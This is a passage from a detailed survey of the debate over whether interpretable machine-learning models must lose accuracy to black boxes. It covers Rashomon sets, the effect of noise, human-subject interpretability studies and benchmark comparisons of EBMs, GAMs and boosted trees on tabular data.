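This argument depends heavily on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If so, the single best model has one too, and a fairly good simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is tiny. A large set adds more simple models to choose from. It also allows a cruder approximation, because a simple model can be further from the best one and still fall inside the set.

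So it matters a great deal whether the simple class approximates the complex one. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable, because trees can approximate any function and any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But a deeper tree may be unreadable, while a tree limited to depth five has at most 32 endpoints. The assumption fails in the earlier example of two drugs, where every additive model disagrees with the perfect tree about at least a quarter of the patients. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice.

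They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven in each round of testing, and compared it with the performance of logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. On every data set with a large ratio, the five methods scored within about 5 percentage points of one another. The methods also scored similarly on some data sets with a small ratio.

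The "large" ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less. Semenova and colleagues also set a generous margin, θ, of 5 points. A model that made 50 more mistakes per 1,000 training cases than the best one still counted as good, though a hospital might not consider the two equally accurate.

### What noise does to a gap

Rudin argues that so many models are nearly as good as the best because of noise, meaning that the features do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two patients with identical records can leave hospital on the same day, and only one of them may be readmitted.

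A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a complex rule predicts every patient's outcome correctly, and a simple rule disagrees with it about 5 per cent of patients. The complex rule is then 100 per cent accurate and the simple rule 95 per cent. Now let chance reverse each outcome with probability ρ. A prediction counts as wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right before and the outcome flipped. If R(f) is the original error, the new error is

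(1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ(1 − R(f)) = (1 − 2ρ)R(f) + ρ

The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared. Noise therefore multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.4 when ρ = 0.3.

| | Error without noise | Error when 30% of outcomes flip |
|---|---|---|
| Complex rule | 0% | 30% |
| Simple rule | 5% | 32% |
| Gap | 5 points | 2 points |

If the hospital treats models within two points of the best as equally good, the noise has brought the simple rule into that group without changing the rule itself.

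A two-point gap is also easy to miss. In a test on 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If one team tests the complex rule on 1,000 patients and another tests the simple rule on a different 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, larger than the gap.

Testing both rules on the same 1,000 patients would be more careful and work better. The rules would disagree on only about 50 patients, and the complex rule should be right for about 35 of these and the simple rule for about 15. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points, and an ordinary paired test would detect the gap roughly four times in five. Noise has made the advantage smaller and harder to detect, but the complex rule would still make about 2,000 more correct predictions over 100,000 patients.

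The source of the noise also matters. If 30 per cent of patients have a different outcome through luck, the complex rule's real advantage is only two points. But if clerks recorded 30 per cent of the outcomes wrongly, the complex rule predicts the true outcome for five more patients in every hundred, even though its measured advantage is only two points. Readmission, re-arrest and loan default probably involve far more luck than misrecording, which favours Rudin's reading.

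### From noise to simpler models

The calculation took both rules as given, but in practice somebody has to learn them from limited data, and noise affects the learning too. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a chain of four steps that leads from noisy outcomes to simple models. They prove part of the chain and support the rest with experiments.

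**Noise makes the loss more variable.** The loss for one case is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its variance is R(1 − R), where R is the error rate. In the example above, the variance of the complex rule's loss rises from 0 to 0.21. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises whenever each outcome flips independently with the same probability, below one half, as long as some model in the class beats a coin toss by a set margin. They prove similar results for noise that differs between groups of people and for a kind of noise that pushes the two outcomes closer together.

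**A more variable loss makes overfitting worse**, meaning that a model's training error becomes a poorer guide to its true error. The theorem here covers finite classes and gives an upper limit on how much a nearly optimal model's training error can understate its true error. One term in the limit is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss divided by the square root of the number of training cases. A higher limit does not prove that the actual gap is larger, and Semenova and colleagues present the theorem as motivation because nobody can calculate the limit from real data.

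**The analyst picks a simpler class of models.** Someone who checks a model on held-out data will notice the overfitting and restrict the search. The support for this step is experimental, since it concerns what sensible people do. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets and used cross-validation, a routine test on held-out cases, to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, cross-validation chose shallower trees, and it also chose fewer trees for boosted models. A simpler model is not necessarily interpretable, though, since a sum of 50 trees is simpler than a sum of 200 but nobody can read either.

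**In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good.** This fraction, the Rashomon ratio, falls as trees get deeper because each extra level of questions multiplies the number of possible trees faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for complete trees built from yes-or-no features, with a limit on the number of features. They assume that every endpoint of every good tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some features are bad, in the sense that no tree built from those alone is good. Beyond this special case, they rely on calculations across 19 data sets, in which the ratio fell as they moved from shallow to deep trees, or from linear models with one feature to linear models with four.

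The ratio in the fourth step compares each model with the best model in its own class, so a high ratio among trees with a single split doesn't show whether those trees can compete with deep ones. Evidence that they can has to come from the held-out data in the third step. After reaching a class with a high ratio, Semenova and colleagues apply the packing argument again to suggest that an even simpler class may also contain a good model. This relies on the same assumption about close simple neighbours.

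They also tested a shortcut that does not depend on the analyst's choices. They took 12 data sets, added noise by flipping up to 25 per cent of the outcomes, and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, they found more good trees when the data were noisier. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one.

### Where simple models may fail

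Rudin and colleagues say it is easy to construct cases in which the Rashomon set is extremely small. One way is to let a complicated function determine every outcome, with no noise. Few models will then come close to the best one, and there may be no simple model among them. This also explains why a post-hoc explanation tends to lose accuracy. A simple model that imitates a black box is trained on the black box's outputs, which contain no noise. But the same simple model might still do well at predicting actual patient outcomes.

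Many models can perform well even when the data contain little noise. Images of handwritten digits have little noise, for example, but the digits are different enough from one another that almost any method can tell them apart.

In 2025 Rudin based her whole argument on the distinction between problems with and without noise. Recognising a chair in a photograph is a problem without noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She grants that enormous neural networks dominate such problems in both vision and language, but writes that they "haven't made a dent" in noisy ones. She concludes that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy.

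That goes further than her 2018 statement and her group's theorems. In the two-rule example, the complex rule was still two points better when 30 per cent of outcomes were flipped. The gap closes completely only at 50 per cent, when no model can do better than chance. With few training cases, the simple rule might still do better because noise makes the complex one harder to learn, but that advantage fades as training cases are added.

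Her position is also easier to defend because she counts more models as simple than Breiman did. She includes anything small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a GAM or an optimised tree. Linear models were about the best possible for the manhole problem, but she says many other noisy problems need slightly more complex models. She cites Hoadley's credit models at Fair Isaac as early support, because those with 27 to 36 features all performed the same on test data. Rudin calls this result the norm, although Breiman had called it an exception.

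A good simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. Finding the best small tree, rule list or points-based scorecard is computationally hard in the worst case, and Rudin lists this among the main obstacles to interpretable models. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand, adding and dropping features and rounding the weights, before software helped him finish. According to Rudin and colleagues, the older algorithm CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, the set of near-optimal models. A newer algorithm found the seven-endpoint tree for FICO's data in 8.1 seconds.

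Rudin and colleagues therefore advise analysts to train black boxes first, to see what accuracy is possible, and then to try to match it with a modern interpretable method. If that fails, the analyst may not know whether no good simple model exists or the search missed one. A program such as CORELS can prove that it has found the best rule list on the training data, which removes that doubt for rule lists but not for other kinds of model.

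They prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but they accept a black box if it is always right, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

In her 2026 talk, as INFORMS reports it, Rudin again argued that noise leads to simplicity, and she described a harder case than loans or re-arrests. A widely used black box predicted breast cancer risk years in advance from mammograms. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and replaced some of its opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides. The new model was much simpler and performed "nearly as well". Whether a woman develops cancer years later is a noisy outcome, but the model works from images rather than a table of meaningful features, and here interpretability seems to have reduced accuracy slightly.

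## The case that it depends on the task and on who must understand the model

Rudin and the defenders of the trade-off disagree about accuracy, but they mostly agree that small trees and linear models are interpretable and that forests and neural networks are not. Some researchers object that whether someone can understand a model depends on who they are and what they need to do with it, so researchers should measure understanding in people. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* describes an early proposal of this kind by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which a model that assists with a task is interpretable if people do the task better with its help.

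On this view, nobody had measured the explainability axis of DARPA's chart. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it with medical students. They trained five kinds of model to detect heart disease from patient records and tumours from brain scans. About 100 students per data set rated each model's explanation of its predictions on a seven-point scale. Decision trees and random forests got the best ratings on both data sets, although each forest contained 100 trees. Linear regression, which such charts usually put at the explainable end, did no better than a support vector machine. Herm and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "much less gradual" than the charts suggest.

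However, the ratings measure how good an explanation seemed to the students. The forests were probably rated well because the students saw a drawing of a tree, which they could like without being able to use.

### Students, houses and four systems

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks based on two public-policy problems. The first was predicting which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of them. The data had 1,044 records with 33 features. The second was predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of the houses. The data had 21,613 records with 20 features.

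On each problem, the best black box had an overall accuracy of 89 per cent and the best interpretable model 88 per cent. Bell and colleagues also used a measure tied to the limited resources, *precision at 25 per cent*, which is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct among the quarter of cases with the highest scores. On the pupil data, the best models of both kinds scored 0.77. On the house data, XGBoost, a version of boosted trees, scored 0.85, and the best interpretable model, a decision tree, scored 0.78.

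That seven-point gap is the study's only sizeable accuracy advantage for black boxes, and it looks fragile. About a quarter of the houses were above the price threshold, so if assessors visit a quarter of all houses, the share of visits that find an expensive house should roughly equal the share of expensive houses found. But XGBoost found 77 per cent of the expensive houses, against 74 per cent for the best interpretable models, a lead of only three points. The seven-point gap may therefore come partly from how many houses XGBoost flagged within the top quarter. The study also tested only standard trees and linear models as its interpretable models, not GAMs or optimised trees.

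For the experiment, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people per problem through an online platform. Those who saw the pupil data worked in education, and those who saw the house data worked in real estate. Each person used one interpretable and one black-box system, in random order, out of four:

- a decision tree, with its diagram
- a linear regression, with its formula and cut-off
- a random forest, with nothing extra
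- the same forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that shows how much each feature contributed to one prediction

Everyone also saw which features mattered most to the model overall. Nobody used XGBoost, and the random forest they did use was no better than the tree at picking out expensive houses (both had a precision of 0.78).

In the first task, people had to predict how the system would classify a pupil or a house. In the second, they saw a case with the system's output and had to name the feature that most influenced the system's outputs overall. They then answered questions about how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

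The main analysis compared 160 answers for each kind of model on each problem. People were about as good at anticipating black boxes as interpretable models (p = 0.296 on both problems). The differences in naming the most important feature were not statistically significant either (p = 0.087 for pupils and 0.108 for houses). Bell and colleagues show their confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but they published the answers to the second task, and Wilson's formula for proportions gives these intervals for the pupil data:

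| System | Model's accuracy | Named the right feature | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 82% | 65 of 83 (78%) | 68–86% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 72 of 77 (94%) | 86–97% |
| Random forest | 87% | 60 of 69 (87%) | 77–93% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87% | 87 of 91 (96%) | 89–98% |

Overall, people were right 92 per cent of the time with a black box and 86 per cent with an interpretable model. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from almost exactly zero to about 13 percentage points in favour of black boxes. The data are compatible with a tie or a fair-sized advantage for black boxes on this task, but hardly with an advantage for interpretable models, so "no significant difference" is a slightly misleading summary.

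The averages also hide differences within each kind of model. On the house data, people were significantly worse at anticipating the predictions of the random forest without SHAP than those of the decision tree (p < 0.001), while people who had SHAP did at least as well as those with the tree. Combining the forests with and without SHAP into one "black box" group hides this difference. People also anticipated the linear regression's predictions less well than the tree's (p = 0.002), although they had the whole formula and could in principle have calculated the answer.

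People also rated the interpretable systems as significantly more confusing on both problems. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, since a plain black box gives people little to read. On the pupil data, even people who called the black box confusing predicted its output well. The researchers compare it to a television, which most people can use without knowing how it makes a picture.

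### Misreading a tree

The decision tree produced the worst results on the second task. Bell and colleagues report that people often chose the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, whether or not it was the most important.

A feature's importance usually means how much it improves the predictions across the whole decision tree, so the feature used in the first split may not be the most important. It is easy to assume that it is, because the first split applies to every case. Suppose a tree splits houses first by living area and then by construction quality on every branch below. Together, the later splits may do more to separate expensive houses from cheap ones than the first split did. A split at the bottom may decide the outcome for the few cases that reach it but have no effect on the rest.

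Of the 76 people who used the tree on the house data, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who used the linear regression, 71 chose the grade. The people with the tree had also received an explanation of which features mattered, but many seem to have trusted their own reading of the diagram instead.

The wording of the task may explain some of these errors. Bell and colleagues admit that showing people one house and then asking about the whole model was confusing, and that some people answered about that house instead. For a single house, the last question on its path down the tree is a sensible answer.

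Even so, the result is a problem for judging interpretability by a model's form. The medical students rated trees among the best explanations, but in this study people shown a tree were the worst at identifying what mattered in it.

### Anticipating a model and auditing it

An advocate of interpretable models can reply that these tasks measure the wrong thing. A teacher who knows that a pupil did badly in first year can guess that almost any sensible model will predict failure. First-year grade was in fact the most important feature in the pupil data. The teacher would be right about most pupils without having learned anything about the model, and might never notice that it, say, lowered the predicted risk for pupils who were often absent. Auditing means looking for that kind of fault, usually in cases where the model does something unexpected. Auditors also have more time. Participants spent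 nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, which leaves little time to work through a formula. (Later experiments, covered below, test directly whether people catch a model's errors.)

The other common reply, that lay people are not domain experts, applies only partly here, because the participants worked in education or real estate. But they were not the tax assessors who would use the system, they had no stake in the pupils or the houses, and they were seeing the models for the first time. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that first contact can be misleading. If interpretable models overwhelm people because the models are unfamiliar, the effect should wear off with use, but only studies that follow users over time can show whether it does.

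The experiment shows that people don't automatically understand a small tree or a linear formula. An organisation that gives its staff ten minutes with one shouldn't expect them to understand it better than a random forest with a good summary. The experiment can't show whether the forest would be as easy to audit, or whether the result would hold for a rule list or a GAM, which nobody in the study used.

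### What slows people down

Even within one family of models, some kinds of complexity are harder for people to follow than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules that can apply in any order. They used fictional aliens to stop people from relying on prior knowledge. In one version, a computer had learned which foods each alien liked in different situations. In the other, it had learned which drugs to prescribe for an alien's symptoms.

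People had to work out the system's recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suggestion right or wrong. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to vary one kind of complexity at a time. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly, and the range covers the food and drug versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
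| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds, not significant |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules reuse, such as "sunny and nodding, or calm". Going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10 seconds.

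*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out each concept in full than when it used a name defined separately. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because names allow shorter rules. Perhaps people preferred reading one long line to looking up a definition.

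These results matter because developers give up accuracy to limit whichever kind of complexity they think hurts users. Lage and colleagues note that designers of decision sets have worked to reduce overlap between rules, which is much like reducing repetition. If repetition hardly slows anyone down, a model that loses accuracy to avoid it gains very little. The number of rules is also a poor measure of complexity, because two models with ten rules each can differ greatly in how many concepts a reader has to keep track of.

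None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected how often people were right. Lage and colleagues had told them to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes about what would happen if a fact changed than about what the system would recommend, which is a reason for caution about tests that only ask people to predict an output.

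The results also apply more to people who are comfortable with logic than to the general public, because only 367 of the 900 recruits passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Lage and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to experts, and nobody knows whether a doctor would find a familiar medical concept as demanding as an invented one about aliens.

### When the choice is a real dilemma

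If understanding depends on the user and the task, the trade-off may exist in one workplace and not in another. Grote and Buchholz, who are philosophers, try to say when. A true trade-off, they argue, has to meet two conditions:

1. Two aims conflict, so that nobody can satisfy both at once.
2. The choice between them is hard. Each option is better in some relevant way, and neither is as good as the other in every relevant way.

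Many philosophers of machine learning think that settling such a conflict requires a moral or social judgement, such as how many wrong diagnoses to accept in exchange for human oversight. Grote and Buchholz reply that one of the two conditions often fails once developers have specified where and why they will use a model. Epistemic considerations, meaning those about knowledge and evidence, are then enough to decide.

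Their example of the first condition failing is the tie between COMPAS and a three-rule list. The comparison on FICO's loan data would have been a better example, because its black boxes were certainly complex.

The second condition fails for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The network is opaque, and biologists would like to understand how proteins fold as well as predict the result. But they can treat each predicted shape as a hypothesis and test it in a laboratory. Nobody is close to understanding the mechanism of folding, so a readable model is not a serious rival for now, and the most accurate model is the clear choice. The argument works here because the purpose is narrow and scientists can check a prediction before relying on it. Ranking prediction above understanding is still a value judgement, but it concerns what scientists want to know and doesn't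 require anyone to weigh harms to different people.

Medical imaging is a much harder case for Grote and Buchholz's view, because a missed tumour harms a patient directly and doctors also need to know when to distrust the model. They suggest networks that compare parts of a new image with typical examples learned in training, so that a radiologist can see which comparison led to the result. They report that one such network for mammograms comes close to the best accuracy, which still leaves some conflict between accuracy and interpretability. They also acknowledge that they have changed what "interpretable" means, since the model is a deep network rather than a simple model.

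Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. A black box finds 54 of the cancers and the more readable network finds 52, with the same number of false alarms. If the readable network's comparisons help radiologists catch three of the cancers it missed, and radiologists can't do the same with the black box, the readable network leads to better diagnoses and the clinic has no dilemma. Grote and Buchholz mention this possibility but doubt that existing studies of users support it. A trial could settle whether the comparisons help. If they don't, the clinic has to decide whether being able to give patients a reason is worth missing two more cancers, and more data on accuracy won't answer that question.

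They concede that some cases may have no epistemic solution. Their claim is best read as advice to specify the use first, then look for a model that satisfies both aims, and turn to moral values only if the conflict remains. They leave out large language models and similar systems, partly because it is unclear what accuracy means for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Adding time

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, consider how much time developers have, a factor both sides tend to leave out. They say that on some real tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time can improve performance only by giving up some explainability, and vice versa. With more time, the team may be able to improve one without reducing the other.

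A team with two weeks to build a model, for example, might have to choose between boosted trees with 80 per cent accuracy and a rule list with 75 per cent. After six months of cleaning data and building better features, its rule list might reach 80 per cent. Whether people report a trade-off or call it a myth might therefore depend on when they look at the project. Rudin's work on New York's manholes fits this pattern.

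Crook and colleagues think Rudin compares simple models and black boxes unevenly. She counts what a team can achieve with a simple model in months of work, but not what it could achieve with a black box by spending the same months studying its internal workings. They also doubt that the Rashomon argument holds in every field. How much extra time helps depends partly on the data, since some tasks may need features too numerous or subtle for anyone to write down.

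They propose treating the whole project as an optimisation problem. At each moment the current system has a cost, which falls as this score rises:

score = w₁ × performance + w₂ × explainability

The weights w₁ and w₂ reflect the risks of the application. The team tries to minimise its *regret*, which is its total loss over time minus the total loss from the best sequence of decisions it could have made. A readable model available next week may be a better choice than a slightly more accurate one that takes a year, because the old system keeps making mistakes in the meantime.

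No data support the framework yet, and Crook and colleagues describe their three-dimensional graph as idealised, much as DARPA called its chart notional. The framework also requires a numerical measure of explainability. In the experiment with pupils and houses, the ranking of the four systems changed with the task, so a team would first have to decide which task to measure. Someone would also have to choose the weights. Crook and colleagues suggest that a court might care more about explainability and a hospital more about performance, and they include moral risks among the factors that set the weights. Choosing the weights therefore involves the value judgements that Grote and Buchholz hoped to avoid.

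## Accuracy on tabular data

Researchers have compared interpretable models with black boxes on hundreds of tables, and the gap in accuracy depends largely on which model of each kind they chose. A good GA2M is almost as accurate as boosted trees on most tables, while a model small enough to memorise tends to lose more accuracy. The newest black boxes, which appeared after Rudin's 2018 paper, are more accurate than boosted trees. All the results below come from familiar data, meaning test cases that resemble the training cases.

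### How an Explainable Boosting Machine gets its curves

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is the interpretable model that turns up most often in recent comparisons, and its training procedure explains most of its accuracy. On the hospital readmission data, training would go like this:

1. The software gives every patient the average risk of 9 per cent, which is a score of about −2.3.
2. It calculates each patient's *residual*, which is the outcome (1 for a return, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted risk. A patient who returned has a residual of 0.91, and one who did not has −0.09.
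3. It fits a tiny tree to the residuals using a single feature, such as the number of past admissions. Suppose the tree separates out patients with more than three admissions, and 20 per cent of them returned. Correcting their scores in full would mean adding roughly 1. The software multiplies the correction by a small *learning rate*, such as 0.01, and so adds only about 0.01.
4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same with the next feature. Once every feature has had a turn, it starts again, often for thousands of rounds, until the error on held-out patients stops falling.
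5. It adds up all the tiny trees for each feature. Every tree for past admissions asks only about past admissions, so the sum is one step-shaped curve.

The software then freezes the curves and uses a method called FAST to rank pairs of features by how strongly they seem to interact. For each pair, FAST cuts both features once, which sorts the patients into four groups, and checks how much the error would fall if each group had its own correction. In the earlier example of two drugs, neither drug has a useful curve, so everyone starts with a 50 per cent risk. The residuals are then +0.5 for patients who take exactly one drug and −0.5 for everyone else, so the pair ranks first. The software fits the best pairs to the remaining residuals in the same slow rotation.

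Taking the features in rotation matters when they overlap. Admissions in the past six months and admissions in the past year contain much the same information, and a greedier procedure might give nearly all the credit to whichever predicted slightly better. An EBM makes only a hundredth of the correction with each feature before moving to the next, so overlapping features share the credit. The drawback is that one effect can be spread over several plots. In the readmission model, four separate counts of inpatient visits were near the top of one patient's list.

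Boosted trees beat logistic regression partly because they can represent curves and jumps, and partly because the sum of many small corrections is more stable than a single tree. An EBM keeps both advantages, but it can combine only two features at a time, while boosted trees can combine any number. This limit often reduces accuracy only slightly, because larger combinations take so much data to learn. If each feature has ten levels, a pair has 100 combinations and a trio has 1,000, so a table with 5,000 rows has an average of five cases for each combination in a trio. In the readmission data, the GA2M combined features only in pairs and still closed almost all of the accuracy gap between logistic regression and boosted trees.

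### Interpretable models against boosted trees

A result from one hospital is weak evidence, but several groups have made the comparison on many data sets. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of GAM against seven standard models on 20 data sets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones, for a total of 68,500 model runs. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the standard models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees and five black boxes (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks). The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes, and Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. The word "strict", like Rudin's "necessarily", allows for a small or occasional loss.

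*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) illustrates how small the loss in accuracy can be. It compares six models on 40 data sets, 24 real and 16 synthetic. On the real data sets, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094, the EBM 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079. At those averages, out of 10,000 pairs of one case with the outcome and one without, LightGBM would rank 14 more pairs correctly than the EBM. Over all 40 data sets, the EBM had the best average rank of the six models.

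The EBM looks worse on TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up because they distrusted earlier benchmarks. They examined 1,053 data sets from those benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Many of the others were duplicates, were not really tabular or did not involve a real prediction task. They test most models with their default settings and 200 random ones, and also rate weighted blends of the tuned versions. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses.

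On a copy of the leaderboard from mid-2026, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* lists the EBM in 16th place with 1,272 points. That is about 100 points above a tuned random forest, the kind of model to which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, and 310 above linear models. But it is about 160 points below LightGBM. By the Elo formula, LightGBM should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−160/400)) ≈ 72 per cent

of its comparisons with the EBM.

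These results conflict less than they seem to, because Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins. A model that is ahead by 0.001 on seven of ten data sets gets the same rating as one that is ahead by 0.05. LightGBM can therefore beat the EBM on most data sets and still be only slightly more accurate on average. The leaderboard's figures are also for blends of several tuned models, and a blend of EBMs is harder to interpret than a single EBM. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would want to know the size of the gap, and average scores are more useful for that than Elo.

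The choice of data sets can also change how models rank. *OmniTabBench* (2026) repeatedly draws random subsets from a large collection of tables and ranks the models on each. With fewer than 50 data sets, the rankings vary widely, and a model that is not the best overall sometimes comes first. A comparison on twenty data sets can therefore show that GAMs and black boxes are close in accuracy, but not which is more accurate.

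Comparisons with neural networks support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pools published studies that tested both kinds of model on real tabular data, and finds no statistically significant average difference on any of three measures. But the original studies varied widely in how well they described their data and models, and comparisons of GAMs with newer network designs are lacking. Boosted trees also outperformed neural networks on tabular data for years, so matching an ordinary network is a weaker test than matching boosted trees.

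### A spline model on 300 data sets

The largest test of a GA2M so far uses a different design from the EBM. Dimitriadis and colleagues built a model called CoGA2M from *splines*, which are curves made of short pieces joined at points called knots. For each feature, the model combines curves with 4, 16 and 64 knots, so it can follow both broad trends and local detail. Each curve has two versions, one with straight pieces and one with cubic pieces. For a pair of features, the model multiplies one feature's spline by the other's. A final layer adds up all the splines and products with learned weights, and gradient descent trains the whole model together, as in a neural network.

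Dimitriadis and colleagues ran CoGA2M on the 300 data sets of the TALENT benchmark, whose maintainers publish results for about 30 other models. It came 11th of 29 on numerical outcomes, and 7th of 32 on both yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with more than two categories. They describe this as the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it. They used the same settings for all 300 data sets, so tuning might have improved the results.

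CoGA2M is harder to read when a table has more features, because it keeps every pair of features, while an EBM selects a limited number. With 20 features, CoGA2M has 20 curves and 190 heat maps. A person can plot all of these, but probably nobody would study them all.

### The choice of interpretable model

Estimates of the accuracy lost to interpretability depend on which interpretable model is used to represent the rest. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 12 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They count 16 methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, because four appear in both groups. They kept the models small, for example by limiting decision trees to a depth of six. They did not include a black-box model, so their results cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models lose.

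On the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, there was a clear order. The EBM ranked first. Behind it came three methods:

- *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits the data
- IGANN, a GAM that draws its curves with small neural networks
- a linear model with added squares and products of features

Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and ordinary linear models ranked lowest. The EBM, a set of curves and heat maps, ranked above symbolic regression, which produces a single formula, but the difference between their scores was not statistically significant.

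The methods were much harder to rank on the 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method that treats all features as independent, did badly, but there were no reliable differences among the rest. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would win from properties of the data, such as the number of rows and how much the two outcomes overlapped. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes but failed for yes-or-no ones. They suspect it failed because similar cases often have different outcomes, which is close to Rudin's argument about noise.

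A study that uses linear regression as its only interpretable model will tend to exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model when the outcome is a number. Logistic regression represents interpretable models much more fairly when the outcome is yes or no.

The same difference between numerical and yes-or-no outcomes appears in a comparison with a black box. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares XGBoost with a plain GAM (an EBM without pairwise interactions) on 24 data sets. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 with numerical outcomes, but on only 5 of the 10 with yes-or-no outcomes.

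### One curve for working days, another for days off

That paper also introduces a new kind of interpretable model, the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which handles interactions without heat maps. The main example is bicycle rentals, which peak at commuting times on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A plain GAM has to average the two patterns into a single curve for the hour. A GA2M can represent the difference, but on these data it spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps. A CALM has two curves for the hour, and a small decision tree selects which one applies. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

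The designer sets the depth of these trees, which limits how many conditions can determine which curve applies. Deeper trees make a CALM more accurate and harder to read. The table covers the data sets on which XGBoost beat the plain GAM and shows how much of XGBoost's lead a CALM recovered. The figures are medians.

| Depth of the trees | Lead recovered, numerical outcomes | Lead recovered, yes-or-no outcomes | Interactions in the model, numerical outcomes |
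|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 31% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 9.6 |

Within this family of models, accuracy trades off fairly smoothly against ease of reading. Each additional level of depth closes more of the accuracy gap with XGBoost but roughly doubles the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

An EBM with pairs was more accurate than a CALM of depth two on 8 of the 14 data sets with numerical outcomes and on 3 of the 10 with yes-or-no outcomes. But the EBM needed about 15 heat maps, while the CALM needed only about eight more curves than a plain GAM. In a test, 25 people answered 54 per cent of questions about the effect of the hour correctly with a CALM and 34 per cent with a GA2M. The researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two models, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

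### Foundation models for tables

When Rudin called the trade-off a myth in 2018, the strongest black boxes on tabular data were boosted trees and random forests. The strongest now are *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks that their developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. A hospital would give such a network its whole table of past patients and a new patient's record, and the network would return a prediction in a single pass, without any training on the hospital's own patients.

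*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how quickly tabular foundation models have scaled to larger data sets. TabPFN, the first well-known one, could handle up to 1,000 rows in 2022. Later versions raised the limit to 10,000 and then 50,000 rows, and another model, TabICL, handles 500,000. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models dominated on small data sets, while boosted trees remained competitive overall.

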